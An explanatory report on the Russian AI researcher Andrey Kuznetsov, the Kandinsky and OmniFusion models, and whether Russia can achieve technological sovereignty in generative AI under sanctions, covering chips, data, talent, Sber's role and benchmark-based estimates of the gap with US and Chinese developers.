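# Andrey Kuznetsov on Russian technological sovereignty in generative AI

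## Who is Andrey Kuznetsov, and what does technological sovereignty mean in generative AI?

Andrey Kuznetsov is a Russian computer scientist who heads FusionBrain, a laboratory at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. He is also one of the developers of Kandinsky, a family of models that generate images and video. Kandinsky belongs to Sber, Russia's largest bank, which has become one of the country's two leading AI developers alongside the technology firm Yandex.

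In 2022 Western governments imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine. Russian developers have since had to work without official access to the best foreign chips, and the Russian state has made sovereignty in AI a declared goal. Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to build, run and renew a technology that no foreign supplier can cut off. Kuznetsov has inside knowledge about whether Russia has that ability in generative AI, or could get it, and he also has a stake in the answer.

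### From forged satellite images to Kandinsky

Andrey Vladimirovich Kuznetsov was born in 1986, according to *Kuznetsov Andrey Vladimirovich*, his entry in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical authors. He is not Maksim Kuznetsov, AIRI's director of strategic development. He trained in Samara, a city on the Volga. His CV on hello.cv, *Andrey Kuznetsov*, gives 2010 as the year he graduated from Samara State Aerospace University and 2013 as the year of his thesis. The thesis presented a method for detecting falsified satellite images and earned him a candidate of technical sciences degree, roughly a PhD. He also worked in Samara as an associate professor and as a researcher at the Image Processing Systems Institute.

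Much of his early published work deals with copy-move forgery, in which someone copies part of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image to hide or duplicate an object. In other papers he looked for forgeries by examining the shadows of buildings, the traces of a camera's sensor and the effects of JPEG compression. Later he and his co-authors altered satellite images themselves, using generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other learns to detect them. He then worked on GHOST, a method for swapping faces in photographs and video. Making fakes is closely related to his earlier work on detection, because detectors are trained on fakes.

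Kuznetsov says he has worked since 2018 on multimodal generative AI, meaning models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. In 2022 he became an executive director for data science at Sber AI, the bank's AI arm. Yandex's *Andrey Kuznetsov*, a speaker page for a conference that year, credits him with releasing Kandinsky and Kandinsky 2.0. He describes himself as one of the "core founders" of the Kandinsky family. He is listed eleventh of twelve authors on the later Kandinsky 3 paper, which fits that description because machine-learning papers often list the people who led the work near the end.

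He took over FusionBrain in 2023. The laboratory shares its name with a design for a single model that handles several kinds of data and several tasks. He and his colleagues described the design in a paper that Math-Net.Ru lists under the same year. In 2025 he also took on a multimodal AI laboratory that Innopolis University runs jointly with AIRI. Soon after it opened, he was among 20 young Russian researchers chosen from 152 applicants for an award from the Chinese embassy, according to www1.ru's *Chinese Ambassador's Award for Breakthrough in Multimodal AI Honors Scientist*. The prize included a trip to China, planned for June, to meet researchers there.

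As of 2026, he appears to hold posts at AIRI and Innopolis. His profile on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, lists AIRI and FusionBrain as his organisations and includes papers from as late as February 2026. It is less clear whether he still works at Sber. His CV gives a starting year for that job but no end year, while a later speaker page from Yandex names only AIRI, and www1.ru names only AIRI and Innopolis. He has probably left the bank, though no public source confirms this.

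### AIRI and Sber

AIRI is a non-profit institute whose work ranges from drug chemistry to robotics. Its website lists 266 employees in 36 research groups. Its *Annual report* for 2024 lists 236 publications that year, 66 of them at top-ranked conferences. AIRI's chief executive, the mathematician Ivan Oseledets, also heads the AI faculty that Moscow State University launched in April 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin's Daughter Takes Control of Closed AI Hub at Moscow State University* (2026).

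Sber, formally Sberbank, is a bank with a large technology business. Besides Kandinsky, it develops GigaChat, a family of language models, and sells AI products to consumers and companies. Russia's Finance Ministry owns half of Sber, according to *The Kremlin* (2026), an overview of Russian AI from Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy institute.

The institute almost certainly owes its existence to Sber. In December 2020 the bank's head, Herman Gref, told a conference that Sber would open Russia's first AI institute, according to FORCE's *Russia to Open an International Institute on AI*. It could open as early as January 2021, according to East-West Digital News' *Sber to launch international AI research institute in Russia*. Neither outlet used the name AIRI, but the database OpenSanctions dates AIRI's registration to 24 December 2020, three weeks after Gref spoke, and it is hard to see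 what other institute he could have meant. The founding announcement does not show how much of AIRI's budget comes from Sber today.

The ties in staff and research are easier to document. Semen Budennyy leads a group on new materials at AIRI and is head of research and development at Sber AI, according to his Springer Nature profile, *About Semen Budennyy*. Kuznetsov came to AIRI from Sberbank. Scientists from AIRI and the Sber company SberMedAI built a medical assistant on GigaChat that now runs in the app of Sber's health business. AIRI lists the Kandinsky 3 paper among its results, while Sber releases the Kandinsky models. In a statement carried in AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026), the bank gives a single figure of 440 papers in 2025 for itself and its "research partner" AIRI.

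So when Kuznetsov assesses a Russian model, he is often assessing his own work or that of close partners. His statements about what it took to train Kandinsky, including the data and the number of chips, deserve a good deal of trust because few people know better. But his claims about how Kandinsky or GigaChat ranks against foreign competitors need support from someone with nothing to gain.

In August 2024 the US government also put his employer, AIRI, under blocking sanctions, as part of a package against nearly 400 people and organisations. The U.S. Treasury's reason, given in *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action*, is that AIRI conducts AI research and has developed neural networks "related to unmanned vehicles". The department did not say whether it meant military vehicles, although it presented the wider group of technology companies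 as critical to Russia's defence industry.

### What a country needs in order to be sovereign

Generative AI means models that produce text, images, video or sound in response to a request. Most of them start from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. During training, the model predicts something, such as the next word of a sentence or the picture underneath a layer of random noise. The training software measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the next prediction slightly better. After an enormous number of these corrections, the developers have a file of parameters, also called weights, which is in effect the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Training, fine-tuning and answering users' requests all take compute, which is processing power, mostly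 from specialised chips called GPUs.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt the models. These open-weight models complicate the idea of sovereignty. A Russian company that has downloaded a Chinese or American one can keep running it, since nobody can take the file back. But the company cannot count on getting the next version, and it has not necessarily learned how to make one.

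Sovereignty can be split into layers: chips, data centres, data, trained models and people. A country can be strong in one and weak in another.

Chips are the hardest layer to replace, because very few companies in the world can design or manufacture GPUs fit for training large models. Gateway House cites ALTAI, a Russian neuromorphic chip, to support its claim that Russia has a sovereign "stack" reaching from chips to applications. ALTAI is poor evidence of independence in chips, because developers don't train models like GigaChat or Kandinsky on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells.

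Data centres house the chips and supply them with electricity and cooling. Russia's energy industry is an advantage here, but data centres still need GPUs to train models.

Training data comes from both Russian and foreign sources, even though it seems like the easiest layer for a country to supply itself, since Russians produce Russian text. AIRI's medical team trained Moonshot, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays, on a large dataset from Moscow and on public collections such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which American institutions assembled. AIRI keeps the data it has already downloaded but may not be able to get new foreign data, and much the same is true of open-weight models.

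For trained models, sovereignty depends on where the parameters came from. Training a model from scratch requires the full set of skills and a great deal of compute. Fine-tuning a foreign model costs far less and may serve users just as well, but it relies on someone else for the most expensive step.

The people who know how to do all this can leave. More than 100,000 technology professionals have left Russia since 2022, according to Gateway House. But Oseledets wrote in AIRI's report for 2024 that many of its staff had come to Russia from abroad to join, though he didn't give a number.

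Sanctions since 2022 have cut Russia off from Western chips, software, capital markets and technology partnerships, and companies such as Microsoft and Oracle suspended operations there. Sber lost access to Western finance early. A listing dated 24 February 2022 in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the US Treasury's register, bars dealings in the bank's new shares and in new debt with a maturity of more than 14 days. In June 2024 the Treasury warned that foreign banks also risk sanctions for significant transactions with Sber, which makes paying for hardware harder even in countries without sanctions of their own.

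A supercomputer in Moscow shows that a country can control some layers of AI without controlling others. Moscow State University launched MSU-270 in 2024 and reserves it for AI, and Russian scientists use it for Russian projects. *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips* (2026), an investigation by T-invariant, a science outlet critical of the Kremlin, reports that the machine's chips come from the American company Nvidia through a Chinese intermediary. The tender documents listed every component under the brand SOLAR PEAK, which T-invariant calls fictitious. The outlet identified the parts as Nvidia's from the specifications of the cables, nodes and modules. That identification is inferred from documents, but a source familiar with the university also told T-invariant that the machine was largely supplied through grey imports. A model trained on MSU-270 could be built by Russians with Russian data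 and code, but the university would still need smuggled parts or a Chinese supplier to build the machine's successor.

Chinese chips do not fully solve the problem. VTB, another large Russian bank, began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026 and reported that they ran reliably with few changes to its systems. VTB did not distinguish between running existing models and creating new ones, but an engineer told T-invariant that running them on such chips is quite feasible, while creating new ones is much harder because of the software. If the engineer is right, Chinese hardware helps Russia run generative AI more than it helps Russia build and renew it.

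### What the Russian state and Sber mean by the term

President Vladimir Putin set out the official position in November 2025 at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference. "We cannot allow ourselves to become critically dependent on foreign systems," he said (Nuclear Engineering International, 2025). He said Russian specialists must train and fully control the country's language models at every stage, including checking the finished product. He also said Russia must have the supporting infrastructure, including electronic components, data centres and a stable power supply. Taken literally, these requirements cover almost every layer. Putin was most specific about electricity, with a plan for 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades.

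Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, set a lower bar the same month. In *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*, a Reuters interview by Fabrichnaya and Bryanski (2025), he compared AI to a nuclear project and described a new "nuclear club" of countries with their own national language model. He counted seven members, including Russia. He also said Russia needs at least two or three original models, not retrained foreign ones, for sensitive areas such as healthcare, education and online public services, because the rules forbid uploading confidential information to a foreign model.

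Vedyakhin's test covers only trained models, so a country could pass it with a model trained entirely on imported GPUs. He conceded in the same interview that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing, largely because of sanctions. The nuclear comparison also makes the members' position look more secure than it is. A warhead can stay useful for decades, while a language model falls behind within a year or so unless its owner can train a better one, which again requires chips.

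Putin also spoke of "value sovereignty", which concerns what a model tells its users and whose values its answers reflect, and has little to do with supply. Sber has used the idea as a selling point abroad. Kohanets reports in *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*, an article for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, that in June 2026 Vedyakhin outlined a strategy of offering "sovereign" AI to governments in the Global South that distrust the privacy practices and content controls of Western models. At home, the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed Russia's first comprehensive AI bill on 8 July 2026. The bill requires AI systems to conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and the domestic IT industry has criticised this requirement. It also creates a category of "trusted" models, whose developers get preferential access to state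 contracts if they pass a security check by federal agencies.

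## What has Kuznetsov said, and what do his models show, about building generative AI in Russia?

A limited search found no statement by Kuznetsov on chips, data, talent, Sber's role or Russia's prospects, though recordings of his public appearances may well contain some. According to AIRI's Russian-language report for 2023, *Результаты 2023 года*, he spoke at a science festival in China that year and went on a podcast about how to get expert answers out of chatbots. AIRI's *Результаты 2024 года* lists two more podcasts, one called Osnova and one hosted by Egor Bugaenko. AIRI links to these appearances without quoting them. Kuznetsov also has a Telegram channel, Complete AI.

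Kuznetsov's papers and models are better documented than his opinions. They show which parts he and his colleagues built and which they took from abroad, but they are no substitute for his opinions and contain no forecast for Russia. Oseledets predicted in Sklyuev's interview *Иван Оселедец* (2026) that Russia could draw level with China in foundation models by the end of 2027, but nothing links Kuznetsov to that prediction except that he and Oseledets have the same employer.

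### Compute

The most detailed figure for the computing used to train a Russian image model dates from before the 2022 sanctions. Sber released ruDALL-E, its answer to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, in late 2021. Sergei Markov, who headed experimental machine learning at the Sber company SberDevices, said in Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E* that training it took 24,256 GPU-days and was the largest computing project in Russia at the time.

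A GPU-day is the work that one GPU does in one day. With 1,000 GPUs, the job would take about 24 days (24,256 ÷ 1,000). With 100, it would take about 243 days, or eight months. Both figures assume perfect scaling, where 1,000 GPUs do exactly 1,000 times as much work as one. In practice, the job would take longer because the GPUs have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters and lose time waiting for each other.

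Sber's release notes divide the total between two models, both trained on Nvidia V100 GPUs. The larger one had 12 billion parameters and was already called Kandinsky. It ran for 37 days on 512 GPUs and then for 11 days on 128, or 20,352 GPU-days. The smaller one, Malevich, used the other 3,904. These runs account for the whole published figure, so it excludes any computing Sber did for earlier experiments.

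In 2021, Russia's biggest AI job took a few hundred American chips and a couple of months. Sber still had the chips after sanctions, so it could still do work on that scale. Sanctions become a problem when the chips wear out or when a competitive model needs thousands of newer ones.

One response to a chip shortage is to get more out of each chip. In *FusionBrain*, Dimitrov, Kuznetsov and colleagues aimed for efficient models that apply knowledge from one kind of data or task to another. If this works, a laboratory can train one model instead of several. But the abstract doesn't mention sanctions, and researchers everywhere want efficiency, so the project is weak evidence of a plan to cope with a shortage.

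### How Kandinsky turns text into an image

Kandinsky's design also saves compute. Yandex's later speaker page credits Kuznetsov with the 2.X generation of the model, and he wrote the paper on it, *Kandinsky* (2023), with nine co-authors. The team presented the design as the first to combine an image prior with latent diffusion.

A network called a text encoder first turns the user's prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The image prior then converts this text embedding into an image embedding, which roughly describes what a matching picture would contain. The team used CLIP for the image embeddings. OpenAI had trained this model on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. The two embeddings still differ, and the prior corrects for the difference.

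A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Kandinsky is a latent diffusion model, which does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. Its latents have one-eighth as many points along each side as the finished picture, so a picture of 768 by 768 pixels becomes a grid of 96 by 96. The network has 64 times fewer positions to process, which accounts for most of the reduction in computation.

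During training, the software takes the latent of a real image, $z_0$, and mixes it with random noise, $\varepsilon$:

$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so noise gradually replaces the image. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the embeddings, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, Kandinsky starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the embeddings to steer each step towards the prompt. A decoder then expands the cleaned latent into pixels.

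The complete system has 3.3 billion parameters, with about 1.2 billion in the denoising network and about 1 billion in the prior. Roughly 30% of the parameters belong to two encoders that the team took from elsewhere: the image half of CLIP, and a text encoder built on XLM-R, a multilingual model from Meta. XLM-R helps explain why a Russian model could process prompts in both Russian and English.

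The team measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts generated pictures and real photographs into lists of numbers, and the score measures how far the two sets differ in average and spread, so lower is better. On 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, Kandinsky scored 8.03. That was better than Stable Diffusion 2.1, a leading open-weight model of the period, at 8.59 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 at 10.39, but worse than Google's Imagen, then unreleased, at 7.27.

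By this measure, a Russian team was close to the leaders in 2023. But the developers did the scoring themselves, and FID is a weak test of whether a picture matches its prompt. The result is also old for such a fast-moving field.

The score of 8.03 came from the simplest prior, a single linear mapping that multiplies the text embedding by a table of learned numbers. A far more elaborate prior, itself a diffusion model, scored about 9.9, and with no prior the score worsened to about 26. If one linear mapping is enough to get from text to image, CLIP must already have learned most of the connection between words and pictures. The Russian team trained the network that generates the images, but depended on an American model for much of the link between language and images.

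That dependence is fairly safe, because OpenAI published CLIP's weights. The Russian team also published its weights, a step it described as unique among the top-performing methods. Anyone abroad could then build on Kandinsky as its developers had built on CLIP.

The developers also saved computing on Kandinsky 2.1 by continuing to train the denoising network from version 2.0 instead of starting again. For Kandinsky 3, which Kuznetsov also co-wrote, they reduced the computing needed to run the model. They made a distilled version, a copy trained to do in 4 large steps what the original does in many small ones. Diffusion models often take dozens of steps, but by the team's account the distilled version's pictures are just as good as the original's. This helps a company with few chips serve more users, but it does not reduce the computing needed to train the original model.

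### Building on foreign language models

OmniFusion depends on foreign work more openly. It is a multimodal model that answers questions about images, and Kuznetsov's laboratory trained it with help from Sber AI and SberDevices. AIRI (2023) announced the first version in November 2023 and presented it as a way to combine images and text without expensive training from scratch. The researchers taught an existing language model to understand pictures.

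They did this with an adapter, a small network that sits between an image encoder and the language model. The encoder turns a picture into embeddings, and the adapter converts them into the kind the language model normally gets from words. The language model can then treat the picture as if it were part of the text.

Training starts from an already trained language model and has two stages. In the first, the researchers leave the language model unchanged and train the adapter on captioned images until it produces embeddings the language model can use. In the second, they also adjust the language model, using conversations and questions about images, so that it learns to answer questions rather than only describe images.

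The first version had a language model of 7 billion parameters. AIRI found that on ten benchmarks it was as good as LLaVA, an open competitor with a 13-billion-parameter language model, and in some cases better. Matching LLaVA with a smaller model is a real gain in efficiency, though the developers were again comparing their own model with a rival. At launch the model worked reliably only in English, and Oseledets said it was still learning Russian.

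In their April 2024 technical report, Kuznetsov and his co-authors described versions built on either Sber's GigaChat-7B language model or Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. They released the Mistral-based version to the public.

The two versions show that the team could replace a foreign language model with a Russian one. The team would have to retrain the adapter, because an adapter trained for one language model will not fit another, but this takes far less computing than training a language model. If the French company Mistral stopped publishing weights, Kuznetsov's team could carry on with GigaChat. Russian developers outside Sber's circle were in a weaker position, because they could download only the Mistral-based version. The image encoders that the team tested also came from abroad, including Google's SigLIP and the Chinese InternViT.

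FusionBrain was still improving finished images in November 2026, when it announced a way to repair AI-generated photo shoots, according to CNews' *ИИ-фотосессии без «почти»* (2026). Image generators often produce a face that doesn't quite match the right person, or turn the small print on a product label into squiggles. The new method uses an ordinary photograph of the person or product to correct only the face or label in the finished picture. This is useful work and a sensible choice for a laboratory with limited compute. But the method starts from a picture that another model has already made, so it is little evidence of whether Russia can train the next large generator.

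### Data

Most of Kandinsky's training data came from abroad. For version 2.1, the developers trained the denoising network on 170 million image-text pairs from LAION, a German non-profit that compiles its collections from an American archive of the web. They then fine-tuned it on about 2 million high-quality images, including a set of Russian landmarks, which global collections cover badly.

To address one such gap, Kuznetsov, Igor Markov, Sergey Nesteruk and Denis Dimitrov published RusTitW in 2023, a dataset for recognising Russian text, such as street signs, in photographs of everyday scenes. English had many good datasets of this kind, but the team found none available for Russian. People labelled the real photographs by hand. The team also published artificial examples and the code for generating more. Generating examples is cheaper than hand-labelling, but artificial images rarely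 capture all the blur, odd angles and bad lighting of real ones.

A dataset like this is a form of technological sovereignty that needs few chips. Building one takes people who read Russian and some money to pay them, and no foreign supplier can withhold either. But RusTitW trains a model to read text, a much narrower task than what a general image generator has to learn.

CRAFT, a study of Russian cultural images, comes closer to what Putin called value sovereignty. Viacheslav Vasilev and colleagues on the Kandinsky project wrote it, without Kuznetsov. They argued that image models represent individual cultures poorly because their training data leans towards Western Europe and America. They collected images and descriptions tied to Russian culture and used them to train Kandinsky 3.1 further. Human judges found that the model then represented Russian culture better. Because the team started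 with an existing model, the result supports the idea that a country can adapt a generator to its own culture with fairly modest resources. Training a foreign open-weight model on the same data would probably have had much the same effect.

### Talent

Kuznetsov gained some of his own experience through foreign companies. He worked in a Samsung laboratory in St Petersburg and completed more than 30 computer vision and machine learning projects through Upwork, an American freelance marketplace, according to hello.cv. Upwork stopped doing business in Russia in 2022, so young researchers there can no longer gain experience through it.

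Russian institutions are training replacements. AIRI's summer school received 941 applications for 90 places in 2024, up from 700 for 80 the year before. Andrey Gromyko, a trainee at FusionBrain, was on the Russian team that came first on total points at the 2024 International Olympiad in AI. FusionBrain, together with AIRI's medical AI researchers, also finished in the top five of a competition to build medical models whose decisions doctors can interpret. Teams from Johns Hopkins and Stanford were also among the top teams.

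AIRI's researchers kept some contact with colleagues abroad after the United States sanctioned the institute in August 2024. The institute lists EMNLP in the United States and NeurIPS in Canada, both held later that year, among the conferences where its staff presented work.

AIRI chose these examples for its own annual report, so they show it at its best. They are good evidence that Russia still produces people who can do this work, but they don't show how many of those people stay. Foreign employers would also like to hire students who win international medals.

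### Sber and AIRI

The papers suggest that, roughly, AIRI supplies researchers and Sber supplies much of what they work with. For OmniFusion, Sber's contribution included GigaChat-7B, a model that was not publicly available for Kuznetsov's laboratory to download. Sber has also continued the Kandinsky product line, most recently with video models for teaching robots about physics, according to CNews' *Нейросеть Kandinsky обучит роботов законам физики* (2026).

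This arrangement has advantages under sanctions. A bank can pay for training runs that a university could not afford, and it has reason to keep paying because it sells the results. But this also means that Kuznetsov's models are evidence of what researchers can do with Sber's backing. A Russian university or start-up with equally good researchers might be able to build the adapters and datasets but have no way to train the underlying large model.

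## Is Russia keeping pace, and on whom does it depend?

Few Russian organisations besides Sber can afford to train a large model, so whether Russia keeps pace depends mostly on Sber and its main rival, Yandex. Several people in the industry have estimated how far Russia is behind the leaders, but Kuznetsov is not known to have done so.

### Estimates of the gap

In September 2025 industry leaders put Russia about six months behind its global competitors, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), which drew on a report in the Russian business daily Kommersant. Maxim Malyshev, head of the Russian company Notamedia.Agency, was more pessimistic, telling Kommersant that Russia lagged "significantly" because its companies had started later and had less computing power and training data.

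Oseledets, AIRI's chief executive, gave a more specific estimate in an October 2026 interview with Sklyuev. He put China about half a year behind the United States and Russia a few months behind China. If "a few" means three or four, Russia is about nine or ten months behind the United States by his estimate.

The two estimates, made a year apart, don't establish that the gap grew from six months to ten. The "global competitors" of 2025 may have included Chinese companies, and neither estimate came with an explanation of how the gap was measured.

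Oseledets also thought Russia could draw level with China by the end of 2027, about 15 months after the interview. Russian developers are three or four months behind, so they would have to match 18 or 19 months of Chinese progress in 15 months, advancing roughly 20 to 27% faster than the Chinese. That may be possible, because following is easier than leading, but Oseledets describes Russian researchers as working with fewer resources.

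Mironenko reports in *How Russia is losing the AI race* that Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on machine learning, told The Bell, an independent Russian news outlet, that Russia was "about a generation and a half" of models behind. The article is undated but mentions the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it is probably from 2025 or later. If a generation lasts six months, the gap is nine months, much the same as Oseledets's estimate. If it lasts a year, the gap is eighteen months. The two disagree more clearly about whether the gap will grow. Babushkin expected it to widen because high interest rates make it expensive to borrow for large investments, while Oseledets expects it to close.

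Oseledets has a stake in his answer because he runs an institute that depends on continued support for Russian AI. His interview appeared in the partner section of the newspaper Vedomosti. A gap of a few months suits anyone seeking funding, since Russia could close it but would need money to do so. The Bell's founders, for their part, started it after losing their jobs at another news outlet under Kremlin pressure.

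### What a lag in months measures

The most common way to measure the gap is to pick a benchmark score and count the months between when a foreign model first reached it and when a Russian model did. The result depends heavily on which benchmark and which foreign model are chosen.

Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is a good example. Sber released it on 6 July 2026 and let developers download it, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026). It has 432 billion parameters but uses only 28 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. On its page for the model, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber compares it with its predecessor and with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

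| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a command line) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| MATH 500 (mathematics problems) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| MERA Text (tasks in Russian) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, so Sber was about seven months behind it on the average score. Sber was ahead on MERA, but it was more than seven months behind on Terminal-Bench 2, because it had not yet reached half of DeepSeek's score.

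Seven months may also be an underestimate. DeepSeek had a newer generation, V4, by the time Sber published these figures. Sber compared its base model, the version before training to follow instructions, with the base version of V4 Flash, but the only DeepSeek model it compared with the finished GigaChat was the older V3.2. The only American model in the comparison is OpenAI's GPT-5, which appears only in three tests where a judge chooses between its answers and GigaChat's. GigaChat did well in these tests, but Sber gives no GPT-5 scores for software or mathematics.

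Sber often compares its models with open ones. It compared GigaChat MAX with open models from Meta and Google instead of the leading closed ones, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The comparisons in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* included a version of DeepSeek V3 from March 2025. Comparisons with open models help a Russian company decide which model to install, since it could download those models instead, but they show much less about how far Russia is behind the United States.

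Outsiders have had other reasons to be wary of Sber's figures. Clark (2025) noted in *Import AI 417* that the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, jumped from 0.378 for an open GigaChat model to 0.871 for the closed GigaChat 2 Max, which he found improbable. Clark co-founded the American AI company Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, but nobody outside Sber could download the closed model to check its score. GigaChat 3.5's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can check Sber's claim that its base model scores 80.5% on the same test.

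The MERA results need similar care. In November 2025 Sber's GigaChat Ultra Preview ranked first on MERA, according to Business Report (2025). MERA publishes its results, such as *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), on the website of the AI Alliance, a Russian industry body. Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, chairs the Alliance's supervisory board. There is no evidence that Sber gets special treatment, but a foreign company has little reason to tune its models for a Russian test.

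A harder test can make a gap look much wider. TokenWave AI, a research team in California, built SWE-CoWork from 101 tasks in real software projects. It places each AI agent in a simulated company, where the agent must question its colleagues, write code, test it and report back. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed eight tasks (7.92%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven (6.93%). The other models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, completed one at most, according to LINUX.ORG.RU's *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026). That summary mentions no Russian model.

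The difference of six or seven tasks is too small to rank the models precisely, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is half a year behind on every kind of task. If the Chinese models are further behind on long, messy jobs than on familiar benchmarks, a Russian model that catches up with China will still be far behind the leaders on those jobs.

Comparing release dates gives yet another result. By September 2025, Yandex had already added reasoning to its language model, while Sber was still preparing to do so, bne IntelliNews reported. Yandex therefore led Sber by this measure, which does not account for the quality of their models.

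Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago the leaders had as much processing power as Sber has now. This compute gap may well be longer than the gap in scores, because a company that is behind can read about methods that others used their chips to discover. It may also matter more for the future, since building the next model takes chips as well as ideas.

### What Russian developers released in 2026

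Sber introduced GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026, less than five months after GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4* (2026). The flagship can work for hours without user intervention. Sber also released a version with 37 billion parameters that can run agents on limited hardware, according to *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* (Сергеева, 2026). This pace is good evidence that Sber can still train models under sanctions. An outside test of GigaChat 4 against GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would be better evidence of how good the models are.

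On the same day, Sber presented Kandinsky 6.5, the newest generation of the image and video models that Kuznetsov helped to start. The video model makes clips of up to 10 seconds at up to 2K resolution, according to CNews' *«Сбер» представил новое поколение моделей Kandinsky 6.5 для создания изображений и видео* (2026). It can combine a user's photographs of a presenter, a product and a shop in one scene while keeping their appearance consistent. The image model copies faces more accurately and writes legible text.

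These features are useful, but they don't show whether the clips look better or worse than a competitor's. To find out, someone would have to give Kandinsky and its foreign rivals the same prompts and ask viewers to pick the better clip without knowing which model made it.

On 2 December, Sber released Kandinsky WM 1.5, a world model, which generates a scene and changes it in response to actions. It shows the road from a driver's seat and responds to the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, so developers can simulate crashes and other rare situations for self-driving cars. VerKo (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил Kandinsky WM 1.5* that it has 2 billion parameters and extends an earlier Kandinsky video model. The model scored 78% for normal driving and almost 82% for accidents on a test called PAI-Bench.

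The developers trained the model on accident data, which helps explain its higher score for accidents. VerKo gives no scores for other world models, so readers can't tell from these figures whether 78% is excellent or ordinary. The model generates frames with a delay of up to 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in that time, so the present version would be too slow to help a car decide what to do in an emergency.

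Andrey Ivanyuta, who leads the world model team, wants to fix this by distilling the model into a tiny, fast version that runs inside the car. He told Мулько (2026), in *В "Сбере" рассказали о новой ИИ-модели Kandinsky WM 1.5*, that the model could now generate indefinitely, whereas it used to stop after five seconds. The team made that improvement quickly. Sber had presented the previous version in August, and AIRI was already using it in a road simulator, according to Newsprom.ru.

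On 30 November AIRI presented its own small language model, OCC-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It is meant for agents that hold a conversation while searching for information and using software tools, and it beat the Qwen3.5 model of the same size on ten tests of such work. This is a fair comparison of small models, but it doesn't show how OCC-4B would do against the large models that a company with plenty of chips would use instead.

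### Why critics doubt that Russia can catch up

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) thinks Russia's main problem is its institutions. He accepts that the country has a highly qualified workforce and a record of inventing things, but argues that weak property rights, courts that aren't independent and a lack of political competition stop inventors from turning their work into large businesses. His best evidence is that Russian founders have succeeded abroad. Nebius, set up by Yandex's founder Arkady Volozh, is based in the Netherlands and signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with computing power. A company in Russia could not have made that deal, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants Russian agencies to have access to its data.

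Kiselev also uses Iran as a warning. Sanctions reduced foreign competition, which helped Iranian companies build local versions of Amazon and Uber in the 2010s. Members of the elite then seized the businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up.

This is a strong argument that Russia is unlikely to produce a company like OpenAI, but a weaker one that it can't keep up technically. Kiselev claims that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, yet he names China's DeepSeek as one of the products transforming the world economy, and China's political system concentrates power too. Sber can also keep training GigaChat without selling it around the world, as long as the bank and the state are willing to pay. The lack of foreign customers will matter more if the cost of each new model keeps rising, because Sber's competitors can spread that cost over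 a much larger market.

Mironenko gives more immediate reasons for the lag. Russian companies began to work seriously on language models only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. By then the war had made hardware hard to buy, and nobody had stocked up on GPUs. These cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, so a thousand would cost $30 million to $40 million, plus the extra cost of importing them through unofficial channels. Some important members of Yandex's language model team also left to work abroad, a few of them at OpenAI.

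Russia was less late in image generation, since Sber had released ruDALL-E a year before ChatGPT came out. The late start should matter less as time passes, but the shortage of chips and the loss of staff can keep slowing Russian developers for as long as the war and the sanctions last.

Mironenko also blames censorship. Sber uses a separate model to keep GigaChat away from subjects such as the war and criticism of Putin, and he thinks this filter is so strict that the chatbot is unusable. That is probably an exaggeration, but censorship is a drawback that benchmark scores don't capture, since a model can do well in mathematics and still fail to answer ordinary questions about politics.

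### From American to Chinese suppliers

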